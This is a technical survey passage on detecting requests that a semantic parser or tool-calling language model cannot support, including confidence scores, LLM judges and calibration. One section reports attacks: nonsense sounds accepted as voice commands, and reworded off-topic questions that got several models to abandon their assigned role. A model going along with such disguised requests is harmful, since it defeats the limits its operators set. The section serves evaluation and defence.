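| BERT, separate classifier that runs first | 250 in training | 94.4 | 46.5 |
| BERT, threshold on its probability | 100 to set the threshold | 96.2 | 52.3 |

BERT handled supported requests almost perfectly but missed most unsupported ones when given 100 examples of them. Another 150 examples raised the share it caught by 19 percentage points. The highest share any method caught was 66%, by a classifier that was noticeably worse at handling supported requests.

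An extra class also needs upkeep. If the airline adds a `changeSeat` action, its developers have to remove every seat request from the out-of-scope examples, or the classifier will keep rejecting requests that the system can now carry out.

The design works best for unsupported requests that developers can predict. Rasa recommends a separate class for each one that users often make, so that the reply can be specific. An airline could define a class for seat changes, and the classifier would then recognise "Change my seat to 23A" the same way it recognises a cancellation. That class would not help with a request the developers hadn't predicted, such as a passenger asking to bring a cello.

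### Distance from known requests

Distance-based detectors need only examples of supported requests, which developers usually have. They convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They reject a new request if its distance from the supported examples is above a threshold.

Ferguson and colleagues designed a detector of this kind in 2018, before large language models. A domain-adjacent request may contain only one telling word among several familiar ones, so their method gives more weight to words that are unexpected in their context:

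1. For each word, the method adds up the vectors (the lists of numbers) of the words around it to get an expected vector. The word's weight is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the expected vector and its actual one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a word that fits its context gets a weight near 0. The vectors in this step are adapted to the system's own training sentences.
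2. The method represents the sentence by a weighted average of its word vectors, S = Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ, where vᵢ is the general-purpose vector of word i and wᵢ is its weight.
3. It finds the k training sentences closest to S and averages their distances from it.
4. If the average distance exceeds a threshold, it labels the request domain-adjacent.

Suppose that in "Change my seat to 23A" the words "change", "my", "seat" and "to" get weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, and that the method ignores "23A" because it has no vector. The weights raise the contribution of "seat" from 25% in a plain average to 60%, which moves the sentence away from the requests about changing flights. The word "scrap" in "Scrap my San Francisco trip" may be just as unexpected, but general-purpose vectors are learned from large amounts of text and should place "scrap" near "cancel", so the sentence can stay close to supported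 requests.

The researchers tested the method on the queries described earlier, which they had made unsupported by removing properties from the schemas. They removed one property from each of seven subject areas and two from the eighth, Social. The queries came from Overnight, a dataset that pairs crowd workers' queries with the correct commands.

Each detection score below is the chance that the detector ranks a random unsupported query as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The last two columns show how often the whole system gave the right output when 20% of the test queries were unsupported.

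| Subject | Removed property | Detection score, word weights | Detection score, parser confidence | Accuracy without a detector (%) | Accuracy with word weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Games played | 0.755 | 0.660 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Blocks | Length | 0.827 | 0.738 | 29.4 | 37.1 |
| Calendar | Start time | 0.817 | 0.697 | 61.7 | 67.9 |
| Housing | Size | 0.933 | 0.648 | 46.1 | 57.0 |
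| Publications | Venue | 0.978 | 0.631 | 51.1 | 66.8 |
| Recipes | Preparation time | 0.758 | 0.651 | 57.0 | 55.4 |
| Restaurants | Star rating | 0.941 | 0.730 | 62.6 | 76.4 |
| Social | Start of education, end of employment | 0.545 | 0.573 | 35.5 | 34.5 |

The researchers compared six methods, and this one had the best detection score in five of the eight subjects: Blocks, Housing, Publications, Recipes and Restaurants. In Publications, accuracy rose by 15.7 points out of a possible 20, so the detector must have caught at least 78% of unsupported queries.

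This approach failed on Social. The schema no longer had the start date of a person's education or the end date of their employment, but it still had the end date of education and the start date of employment. Every word that a user needs to ask about the missing properties therefore also appears in supported queries, and only the combination is new. Since no single word marked a query as unsupported, the method gave weight to odd phrasing instead, such as "soonest" in "employees with the soonest finish date". Accuracy fell because the detector rejected more queries that the parser would have handled correctly than unsupported ones.

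The Recipes result is more puzzling, because accuracy fell even though the method had the best detection score there. The threshold may explain this. The detection score averages over all possible thresholds, but the researchers used only one, set so that the detector would flag 3% of a separate development set. A detector can rank queries fairly well overall and still do badly at that one strict threshold.

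A neural network trained to predict which properties a query used did better than other detectors in Social, where it scored 0.813 and raised accuracy to 44.6%. In Recipes it scored 0.505, which is no better than guessing. Developers would need unsupported examples to find out which method suits their system, but distance-based detection was supposed to make collecting such examples unnecessary.

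### Newer distance-based detectors

Modern embeddings represent whole sentences much better than averaged word vectors. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, produce these embeddings with a small pretrained model. They divide the examples of each intent into two clusters because people can phrase the same request in different ways. Cancellations, for instance, might form one cluster around "Cancel my flight" and another around "I can't travel on Friday any more". Each cluster has a boundary whose radius is the average distance of its examples from the centre, plus a margin for their spread. The detector accepts a request that falls inside any boundary and rejects all others.

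They tested this by hiding some of the intents in three datasets during training and treating the hidden ones as unsupported, much as Ferguson and colleagues did with properties. One dataset covers only banking, so its hidden intents are domain-adjacent. The method scored higher than seven older methods at every setting. But all the methods scored lower as the number of known intents grew, which Xu and colleagues attribute to more overlap between supported and unsupported requests.

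That is plausible, since a system with more actions leaves narrower gaps between them. But their measure would probably have fallen anyway. It combines the share of unsupported requests that a detector catches with the share of its refusals that are correct. When fewer intents are hidden, unsupported requests make up less of the test, so a larger share of the refusals will be wrong even if the detector is just as good.

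*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) shows the difference between distant and nearby requests more clearly. Its detector records which internal features of a language model become active, layer by layer, as the model processes supported text, then scores how unusual the pattern is for a new input. The paper compares this detector with a method that trains a copy of the model on supported text and measures how much likelier the input is under the copy than under the original. Neither method needs examples of unsupported requests.

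The new detector scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale when the supported text came from online discussion groups and the unsupported text came from sources such as film reviews. The comparison method scored above 0.99. On CLINC150, the new detector scored 0.74 with a smaller model and 0.84 with a larger one, and the comparison method scored about 0.85 to 0.87. Even with these scores, a threshold that caught 95% of the unsupported requests would also have refused between 48% and 83% of the supported ones.

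Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse for 150 narrow intents, because many of the intents activate the same features. Some apparent errors were also defensible. After training on business news, the detector accepted certain technology stories, most of which were about technology companies' earnings. A request to change seats, by contrast, clearly falls on one side of the boundary, even though its wording is close to that of a request to change flights.

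### A written list of capabilities

A language model can compare a request with a description of what the system does. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) uses a typical prompt, which lists the possible intents, defines an out-of-scope label and asks the model to choose. This design needs no example requests, and when the airline adds an action, its developers only have to add a line to the list.

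They do have to write the descriptions carefully. "Changes existing bookings" seems to include changing seats, so a clearer description would be "Moves a booking to another flight, but cannot change seats."

Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, set rules for the category descriptions in a system that sorts texts. Each description must define its category in general terms, not summarise examples, and any note about the category's boundary must state a general principle. The language model that sorts the texts receives the category names and descriptions without example texts, and it can answer "none" if no category fits.

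A language model given descriptions of the intents still made many mistakes on requests from a live system. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* describes a booking assistant that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. A small classifier proposes three intents for each request. If the request lies far from the supported examples, a language model is given the descriptions of those three intents and picks one of them or "out of scope". Running the language model only on these requests saves computing time.

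The researchers also tried sending the language model every request, using 6,492 real requests that they had labelled by hand. Without extra training, it caught 40% of the unsupported requests. Training raised this to 70%, and raised the share of supported requests that the system classified correctly from 77% to 86%. But about half of the refusals were false both before and after training. The shortlist may be partly responsible. If the classifier leaves the right intent out of its three proposals, the language model is correct to answer "out of scope" based on that shortlist, but the user still gets a false refusal. The language model was also fairly small, with 8 billion parameters.

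The training examples came entirely from supported requests. The researchers took a request, listed three intents that did not include the right one and labelled the pair "out of scope". In *ZeroTOP*, Mekala, Wolfe and Roy (2022) had used a similar method to teach a model to recognise missing details, such as an alarm request that gives no time. They took questions about short passages and deleted the sentence containing the answer, or swapped in a different passage. This training raised an early language model's abstention rate on questions about missing details from 38% to 89%.

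In contrast to both results, the reject symbol that Bacciu and colleagues tried failed on unfamiliar concepts, probably because their parser could learn which topics to reject. When the same request appears once with the right intent on the list and once without it, the model can't rely on the topic and has to compare the request with the list.

Even a capable model can make that comparison badly if the topic matches. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested whether coding agents know when to use a "skill", a packaged procedure for a certain kind of task. The skill on offer was unsuitable for 53 of the tasks, and the agents' models all behaved alike on 44 of these. They all left the skill alone when the task contained a clear sign of a mismatch, such as the name of a different software framework, but wrongly used it when the task asked for a document on the skill's subject that did not require the procedure.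 The seat change resembles the second kind of task because it concerns an airline booking and contains no word that rules out `switchFlight`.

The prompt also needs to give the model suitable ways to decline. In *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, Unlu (2026) wrote four versions of each of eight tasks. The model could complete one version, needed a detail from the user for another, lacked a tool or permission for a third, and could not do the fourth at all. For example, one request was to update a figure in a spreadsheet that the model could not access.

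With ordinary instructions, the model went ahead with 10 of the 24 tasks it should have held back from. When the prompt listed four options (answer, ask for a detail, request access or decline), it went ahead with 2. Adding a checklist of questions about what the task required made no further difference. When the prompt asked for a confidence score as well as a choice, the model held back from all 24, but it chose correctly between asking for a detail, requesting access and declining in only 14, compared with 22 without the score.

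This is a very small test of one model. The model answered in a session that also contained the correct labels, so Unlu treats the results for the structured prompts as an upper limit. The test is better evidence that the options in a prompt matter than of how much they help.

### Requests that only look supported

All these figures come from requests that people or models wrote without trying to fool the detector. A detector can do well on such requests and still accept inputs that someone chose because the system misreads them.

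In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (2019), Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith found that Google Assistant interpreted meaningless sounds as a command and carried it out in a small share of attempts, although most listeners heard no command in them. They also built a banking skill for Alexa and switched on its fallback intent, which should have rejected unsuitable requests. The skill still accepted several sentences that had nothing to do with the banking actions but shared words or grammar with the sample requests.

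Bispham and colleagues argue that voice assistants have to assume that whatever they hear is a relevant request, because they cannot interpret all of human language. The experiments were small and the assistants have changed since, so the success rates are of little use now. The problem with testing remains, because a detector that catches 95% of ordinary unsupported requests may catch far fewer of those that someone has found by trial and error.

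Language models with a written list have the same weakness to very different degrees. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave models 21 roles, such as a bank's assistant or a medical scheduler, each with lists of what to do and what to refuse. The unsupported requests were exam questions on unrelated subjects. The researchers then had another language model reword each question so that it resembled a request on the role's own subject but still asked for the same thing. All the figures are percentages for requests in English:

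| Model | Supported requests accepted | Unrelated questions refused | Reworded questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

Qwen3-235B looks as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary requests, and the two differ only on the reworded questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they had to decline to answer rather than withhold a command. The content of the reworded questions is also unrelated to the role, so they are not domain-adjacent. Still, the results show that some models refuse a request because it looks unfamiliar, not because they have checked it against the list.

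A reminder to follow the original instructions, placed after the user's message, raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate on reworded questions from 4% to 85% and barely affected supported requests. But with the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 57% of supported requests, down from 97%. Developers therefore have to test such a fix on their own model, with both supported and unsupported requests.

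In a test with a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plainly unrelated questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53% after it had accepted one reworded question. A separate detector that receives each request on its own would avoid this drop, but it could not determine what "it" refers to in "Change it to the 8am SFO flight".

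## Estimating whether a proposed command is right

A detector that runs after the parser can use the proposed command as well as the request. It can compare "Change my seat to 23A" with the proposed `switchFlight` command and look for signs of low parser confidence. It can also catch parser errors that can't be detected from the request alone, such as proposing an 8pm flight for a traveller who asked for the 8am one. The goal is a reliable estimate of p, the probability that the command is right, for use in Chow's rule.

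Developers can estimate p from the probabilities the parser assigned to its own output, from how often several attempts agree, from the parser's internal activations, or by asking a second model.

### The probability of each token

Language models write commands as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole command. For example, if a `switchFlight` call has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 99% each but the departure time only 50%, the probability of the whole call is about 46%.

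The product of the token probabilities shrinks as a command gets longer, even if the parser gives every token a probability near 100%, so some detectors use an average instead. Here the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) is 92%, which is high even though the departure time is doubtful. A detector that uses only the lowest token probability gives 50%. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, use a variant that measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens at each step and takes the widest spread as the score.

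Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared such measures on tool calls by eight small open models. They scored how well each measure ranked right calls above wrong ones, using AUROC, the same scale used for the detectors of unsupported requests. Guessing scores 0.5 on this scale. The probability of the whole call scored 0.76, the least certain token 0.72 and the average 0.71.

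The models gave the tokens in their calls an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 when they answered factual questions in prose. The format dictates many of the tokens in a call, such as brackets and the rest of a function's name once the model has begun it. Ye and colleagues therefore counted only the tokens where the model had a real choice, such as which function, parameter or value to use. This barely changed the ranking but made the probabilities more accurate. With this version, declining the least certain 30% of requests raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on tasks that required several calls. Developers can't use the method with many commercial models because those models don't disclose token probabilities.

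### Agreement among several attempts

A developer can also give the model the same request several times, with some randomness, and count how many of the commands match. This works with any model, but five attempts use about five times as many tokens as one.

Commands can match in their exact text, in their structure or in their results. Two differently worded database queries may return the same rows, so comparing results avoids some false alarms. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey from November 2026, notes that running the queries improves detection but takes time and requires a safe environment. That requirement is a serious obstacle for commands that take actions, such as `cancelFlight`. A developer can't run five versions of it on a live booking, so the developer has to compare the text or structure of the calls or run them on a copy.

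Agreement among samples did not improve on token probabilities for tool calls. Ye and colleagues drew ten samples per request, and the best score based on agreement was 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 for the probability of a single call. The models gave most tokens such high probabilities that the samples hardly differed. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B looked up the value of a Rodin sculpture and added the year 1882 in every sample, although the function had no parameter for a year.

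### Internal activations

While a model writes a command, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations, which may contain signs of an error that its output does not show. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, use them as follows:

1. The model writes a tool call, and the detector saves the activations from the model's last layer.
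2. The detector combines the activations at the start of the function's name, the average over the arguments, and those at the closing bracket.
3. A small classifier turns these numbers into a probability that the call is wrong.
4. If the probability is above a threshold, the software blocks the call, asks the user or tries again.

To train the classifier, the researchers removed the correct calls from recorded conversations, had the model write its own, and labelled each one by comparing it with the original. The classifier was 86%, 73% and 74% accurate for three open models. Comparing three samples was about 94% accurate for all three models, but it caught only 45% of the wrong calls for one of them. The classifier is faster because it uses the model's activations and needs no further samples.

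*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one kind of error that can be detected from a model's activations. Models tend to call particular tools, a tendency the researchers measured by asking for calls without supplying a list of tools. When they replaced a tool with an equivalent one under another name, two open models chose wrongly in about half of cases, up from about a fifth. In cases where a model's usual choice conflicted with the supplied list, a detector reading the activations ranked right and wrong choices with a score of 0.81 to 0.84.

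The list always included a correct tool, so these were parser errors. The same detector might help with seat changes if a model tends to call something like `changeSeat` and the airline's list has no such action, but the experiment did not test this.

### A second model as judge

A second language model can judge whether the proposed command is correct, given the request and the schema. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) describes two ways to get a probability from that model. One is to ask for YES or NO and use the probability the model assigns to YES. The other is to ask for a number from 0 to 100, which also works when the model's token probabilities are unavailable.

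Token probabilities and agreement mainly show how confident the parser is in its answer. A judge can compare what the command would do with what the user requested. It can then reject a command even when the parser is completely confident in it, unless the judge misreads the request in the same way.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the commands that score 80% are right. Suppose a parser proposes 100 commands:

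| Confidence | Commands | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 (70%) | 20 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of commands, is 10 points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error.

A parser can be well calibrated and still rank commands poorly. One that is right half the time and gives every command 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which commands to run. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. In the earlier example, a developer with enough labelled commands could replace 90% with 70%, which would correct the calibration without changing the order.

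### Calibration in the parsers of 2023

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) tested parsers on four datasets in *Calibrated Interpretation*, an early large study of this question. SMCalFlow and TreeDST contain conversations with a digital assistant, while Spider and CoSQL contain questions about 200 databases. The parsers were MISO, which builds a command as a graph, and several sizes of the language models T5, BART, Code-T5 and Codegen. The researchers trained all of the parsers except Codegen on the datasets, and instead gave Codegen five similar examples with each request.

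The trained parsers were fairly well calibrated on the assistant's conversations (SMCalFlow) and overconfident on the databases (Spider). T5-small had a calibration error of 1.3 points per token on SMCalFlow and 7.6 on Spider. Spider's much smaller training set seems to explain only a small part of this gap, because cutting SMCalFlow to the same number of examples raised the error only to 2.4. Some of the overconfidence came from strict marking, which counted a query as wrong if it used a different kind of quotation mark. When the researchers compared the queries' results instead, the model they checked was better calibrated but still overconfident.

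Calibration also varied with the model. Larger versions of T5 were better calibrated on the conversations, but the larger BART was worse than the smaller one. The method of combining token probabilities into a confidence for the whole command also affected calibration. On SMCalFlow, BART-large had a calibration error of 6 points when it used the probability of its least certain token and 17 points when it used the average.

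Low confidence was still a useful warning on SMCalFlow. When at least one of three parsers had a confidence below 86% on a request, the three parsers got between 53% and 63% of such requests right, compared with about 96% of the rest. Confidence also fell along with accuracy as requests became less familiar. On Spider, confidence rose as questions became less familiar, which is a bad property in a detector of unsupported requests.

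### Simulating a missing concept

Bacciu and colleagues (2024) tested unsupported requests directly. They divided a parser's failures into four classes: parser errors, out-of-domain requests, commands that cannot run, and ontology gaps, their term for domain-adjacent requests. For example, a question about the crime rate in France is an ontology gap if the schema has no concept of a crime rate.

To simulate ontology gaps, the researchers divided the concepts in a set of Wikidata questions into known and unknown. They trained the parser only on questions that used known concepts, then tested it on questions that needed unknown ones. It produced a runnable command for 46.3% of these, compared with about 93% of ordinary questions. The other unsupported questions failed harmlessly, but constraining the output format could turn many of those failures into misparses.

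The researchers then trained a small neural network to decide which commands to reject, using the parser's average token probability, activations, or both. The unknown concepts in its training examples differed from those in the test, so it could not succeed by memorising them. The scores below are macro F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | Ontology gaps | Out-of-domain | Parser errors |
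|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every command | 0.490 | 0.466 | 0.471 |
| Fixed cutoff on token probability | 0.480 | 0.456 | 0.653 |
| Network with token probability | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.591 |
| Network with activations | 0.498 | 0.466 | 0.474 |
| Network with both | 0.701 | 0.703 | 0.643 |

Activations alone were almost useless, but adding them to token probability raised the score by 5 points for ontology gaps and 15 for out-of-domain requests. For ontology gaps, the combined detector scored 22 points higher than the fixed cutoff, so most of the improvement came from training a network on the token probability. For parser errors, the fixed cutoff was as good as the combined detector.

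The combined detector recognised gaps it had not been trained on, which the same researchers' reject symbol had failed to do. But with a score of 0.701, it still makes many mistakes, and the experiment used one small parser and one dataset.

### Judges against self-agreement

Richardson's July 2026 study gives the most direct comparison of these signals for text-to-SQL. It uses 800 questions about eight databases from BIRD, a difficult benchmark that supplies background notes with its questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote eight queries for each question, and Richardson marked the most common one correct if it returned the same result as a query written by a person. This happened for 45% of the questions.

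| Signal | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| The question resembles the names of the tables and columns used | 0.553 |
| Samples return the same result | 0.613 |
| Samples have the same structure | 0.619 |
| Average token probability | 0.669 |
| Samples have identical text | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
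| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

The best single judge beat the best measure of agreement by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.14). Combining two judges from different companies increased the lead to about 0.15 because they made different mistakes. Knowing whether a query ran and returned rows did not help predict whether it was right.

Most of the errors were in calculations, not in the choice of tables, which helps explain the judges' lead. Queries with more joins between tables were about as accurate as simple ones, but only 28% of queries that needed arithmetic were right. GPT-4o judged the arithmetic queries especially well, scoring 0.81.

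The judge's lead over agreement shrank when the parser improved. With GPT-4.1-mini writing the queries and GPT-4o-mini judging them, the judge scored 0.677 and agreement scored 0.641. On Spider, GPT-4o scored 0.712 as judge, and agreement scored 0.618.

The judges' raw probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an error of 32 points for GPT-4o and 21 for Claude. After Richardson fitted the combination to labelled examples, the calibration error was 3 points. Combining the signals also made abstention more useful, though the results were not impressive. With a target of at most 30% wrong answers, the system answered 27% of questions and got 24% of those wrong. No threshold on agreement alone met that target. Improving the trade-off between risk and coverage would probably require a better parser.

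Asking the parser to check its own work was much less effective. GPT-4o-mini reviewed and revised its queries, which raised accuracy from 45.1% to 46.8%. It then gave 99% of the revised queries a confidence of at least 90%.

Developers who own the databases can train a cheaper judge on past queries. Richardson's trained judges scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on familiar databases but about 0.66 on new ones, where GPT-4o scored 0.71 by the same measure. Trained judges therefore suit an airline with one fixed schema better than a product that customers connect to their own data.

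### How general is the judges' lead?

Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which adjusted token probabilities did better than prompts that asked a model to check SQL. Models have improved since then, and Richardson's stronger judges were not checking their own work.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, found a smaller and less consistent advantage in October 2026. They audited a confidence score used in their own company's product. GPT-5.1 answered each question five times, and a separate call to GPT-5.1 judged the answer:

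| Test | Agreement | Judge | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, first run | 0.721 | 0.715 | 0.771 |
| BIRD, second run | 0.739 | 0.689 | 0.769 |
| Spider | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.837 |

The judge clearly helped when combined with agreement, but on its own it was ahead only on Spider, and only when a language model decided which answers were right. When the researchers instead required results identical to the reference, the judge ranked below agreement in every test.

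The type of question put to the judge also mattered. The product's existing judge, which listed faults in each answer, scored only 0.58 to 0.63. Having Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each Spider question once and checking whether it agreed with GPT-5.1 gave a more reliable improvement. This raised the score for agreement from 0.749 to 0.800, and some of the gain remained under the strict marking.

Together the two studies support using a second model, preferably from another company, but they do not establish a fixed figure for how much it helps.

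### Samples that agree on a mistake

Agreement fails when the model misreads a request the same way every time. Richardson found that agreement was weakest on simpler queries, where GPT-4o-mini was often unanimous and wrong. The judge's lead over agreement was 0.12 on those queries and 0.07 on queries with more complex logic.

Venkat and Anjali's results show that even a stronger parser's samples can often agree on a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 gave 73 wrong answers on Spider, and for 40 of them at least four of the five samples agreed with the answer. The same was true of 107 of the 249 wrong answers on the second run of BIRD. A rule that accepts any answer with at least four matching samples would have accepted all of these.

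A judge can make the same mistake if it lacks the information that would expose it. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative example of a database with a column for each site's location. A query that uses this column to count the sites in one state returns 2, but the true number is 213, because staff stopped filling in the column years ago and now record the state in the site's identifier. Five samples would probably all use the location column, and a judge given only the column names would have no evidence of the error.

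### "Probably wrong" and "cannot be right"

Good calibration on average can also hide far too much confidence on one group of requests. Suppose the airline's parser gives 100 commands a confidence of 90%. The 90 commands for supported requests are all correct, but the other ten, for seat changes, are all wrong. The parser is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence in the seat changes is 90 points too high. If a change of aircraft prompts 60 seat requests instead of ten, and the number of supported requests stays the same, only 60% of the commands given 90% confidence will be correct.

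The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Every question in Richardson's study had a correct query, so the calibration error of 3 points does not cover unsupported requests. The rise in confidence on unfamiliar Spider questions is a warning sign. Somov and Tutubalina also found that adjusted scores stayed poorly calibrated on new databases or new kinds of query.

However, unsupported requests do not always produce high confidence. On EHRSQL's hospital questions, Somov and Tutubalina's detector caught queries for unanswerable questions more readily than wrong queries for answerable ones. In contrast, Bacciu and colleagues found that a fixed cutoff helped with parser errors but not with ontology gaps. EHRSQL's unanswerable questions may have been easier to detect because they had limited variety.

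Ye and colleagues tested requests that the only available function could not serve, such as finding the area of a triangle with a function for body mass index. The models still made a call for between 37 and 215 of the 240 requests, depending on the model. Token probability distinguished these calls from correct ones about as well as it distinguished ordinary errors, with scores around 0.8 on the mixed tests. But using a body mass index function to find an area is a more obvious mismatch than using `switchFlight` to change a seat.

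Even an accurate p does not show why a command is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the seat request had a p of about 9% because the schema probably could not express it. A request for the 8am flight, made over a bad phone line, might have the same p even though the schema certainly supports it. Asking the traveller to repeat the request could fix the second case but not the first.

Token probabilities and agreement mostly measure the parser's choice among the available commands. Deciding that no command can be right requires comparing the request with the whole schema. A judge can do this, but Richardson asked it only whether the proposed query was correct. In one test, the judge scored 0.688 with the schema and 0.692 without it, which is reasonable because all the questions had an answer. For the airline, a judge could reject `switchFlight` without the schema, but it would need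 the full list of actions to know that no other action would work.

A developer can therefore have the judge assess separately whether this command is right and whether any available command could be. Without the second assessment, a system that generates another command after each rejection may eventually produce a wrong command for the seat request that the judge accepts.

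## Guarantees that an executed command is correct

Confidence scores help a system choose which commands to run, but they do not limit how many of those commands will be wrong. Some researchers have tried to prove such a limit, but any such proof depends on assumptions that unsupported requests, such as "Change my seat to 23A", can violate.

### Questions that fit the database word for word

*Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz, 2003) compares an unreliable database interface to a mouse that usually responds to a click but sometimes takes the user somewhere random, which nobody would tolerate. The paper therefore defines a class of questions that software can interpret reliably and presents PRECISE, a system that answers those questions and rejects the rest.

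PRECISE relies on a lexicon, which lists the words that can refer to each part of a database: its tables, its columns and the values in those columns. It builds most of the lexicon from the database's own names and a general dictionary of synonyms. A separate program analyses the grammar of each question to find which words belong together. A question is "semantically tractable" if it meets these conditions:

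- It contains a question word, such as "what", and the lexicon covers every other word except those, such as "the", that add nothing to the query.
- Each remaining word or phrase matches a different part of the database.
- Each column that the question mentions goes with a value or question word that suits it, and each table goes with one of its own columns or values.
- Words that go together in this match also belong together grammatically.

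A user might ask PRECISE "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" about a table of jobs with columns for description, company and platform. "System" is a synonym for platform, and "HP" could be either a company or a platform. If HP were the platform, no column would be left for Unix, so HP must be the company. PRECISE then writes a query for the descriptions of HP's jobs on Unix. If a question has two readings that lead to different queries, PRECISE asks the user to choose.

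Popescu and colleagues proved that, given a lexicon and a grammatical analysis, PRECISE finds every valid reading of a tractable question and no invalid ones. It also recognises and rejects every intractable question. They tested it on several hundred questions for each of three databases. The questions were tractable in 97% of cases for restaurants, 88% for jobs and 77.5% for US geography, and every query PRECISE produced for these tractable questions matched one an expert had written. PRECISE also made no mistakes on 70 new questions per database from graduate students, whereas the precision of a rival system that learned from examples fell by 5.6% on average. The rival ignored any part of a question it could not parse.

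Some of the questions PRECISE rejected were unsupported. It rejected "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because its lexicon did not contain "neighborhood". It also rejected a question about the population density of major US cities. The lexicon had a word for density, but the database recorded density only for states. PRECISE can therefore catch some domain-adjacent requests that use familiar words, which detectors based on wording often miss.

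PRECISE cannot catch every misreading, because it checks readings only against its lexicon. In a follow-up paper, *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues call the theorem an idealisation and acknowledge that PRECISE will misinterpret a question if the user gives a word a different sense from the lexicon's. Suppose an airline's database records how many seats each aircraft has, but not how many are free. Someone booking for a large group asks, "Which flights have 50 seats?" Every word fits the lexicon, so PRECISE would list the flights on 50-seat aircraft, including the full ones.

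The follow-up also shows how much PRECISE's accuracy depends on the theorem's assumption that the grammatical analysis is correct. Of 448 questions about air travel, 95.8% were tractable, but with an off-the-shelf grammar program PRECISE produced the right query for only 61.9%. The program had been trained on newspaper text and treated "list" in requests such as "List all flights" as a noun. Retraining it on 150 labelled questions and using the lexicon to correct its output raised the figure to 94.0%, and correcting the remaining grammatical errors by hand raised it to 95.8%.

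### Acting only when every consistent mapping agrees

PRECISE takes its lexicon as given. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, prove a similar guarantee for a parser that learns from examples what words mean. The difficulty is that an example pairs a whole question with a whole command, so it does not show which word produced which part. Their illustration has three training examples:

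| Question | Parts of the command |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | `city`, `IA` |
| cities in Ohio | `city`, `OH` |
| area of Iowa | `area`, `IA` |

A mapping gives each word zero or more parts of a command and adds them up. Exactly four mappings fit these examples, because either "area" or "of" could produce `area`, and either "cities" or "in" could produce `city`. The examples do not settle which mapping is right, but for "area of Ohio" it makes no difference. The words of that question satisfy

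area of Ohio = cities in Ohio − cities in Iowa + area of Iowa,

and the same sum for the commands gives {`city`, `OH`} − {`city`, `IA`} + {`area`, `IA`} = {`area`, `OH`}. All four mappings produce this output. For "area in Ohio" they produce four different outputs, so the system answers "don't know".

Under the unanimity principle of Khani and colleagues, a system acts only on safe inputs. An input is safe if all the mappings in a chosen family that reproduce every training example give the same output for it.

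A system that answers only safe inputs makes no mistakes if the training examples are correct and the family of mappings includes the true one. The true mapping reproduces every example, so it is in C, the set of mappings that fit the data. All the mappings in C agree on a safe input, so their shared output is the true one. No other rule could answer more questions with the same certainty, because at least two mappings in C disagree on any unsafe input, and either could be the true one.

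The proof does not require new requests to resemble the training examples. Someone who deliberately chose unhelpful training questions could make the system abstain more often, but not act wrongly.

The set C may contain infinitely many mappings, especially if the family allows fractional counts, which make the calculation faster. Khani and colleagues found that checking two mappings is enough. They choose one well inside C and pick another at random from a small ball around it. If the mappings in C disagree about a request, those that agree with the first one fill only a thin slice of the ball, like a line across a disc, and a random point has no chance of landing on it. So if the two chosen mappings agree, all the mappings in C agree with probability 1. Allowing fractions adds mappings to C, which can make fewer inputs safe but cannot introduce a wrong answer.

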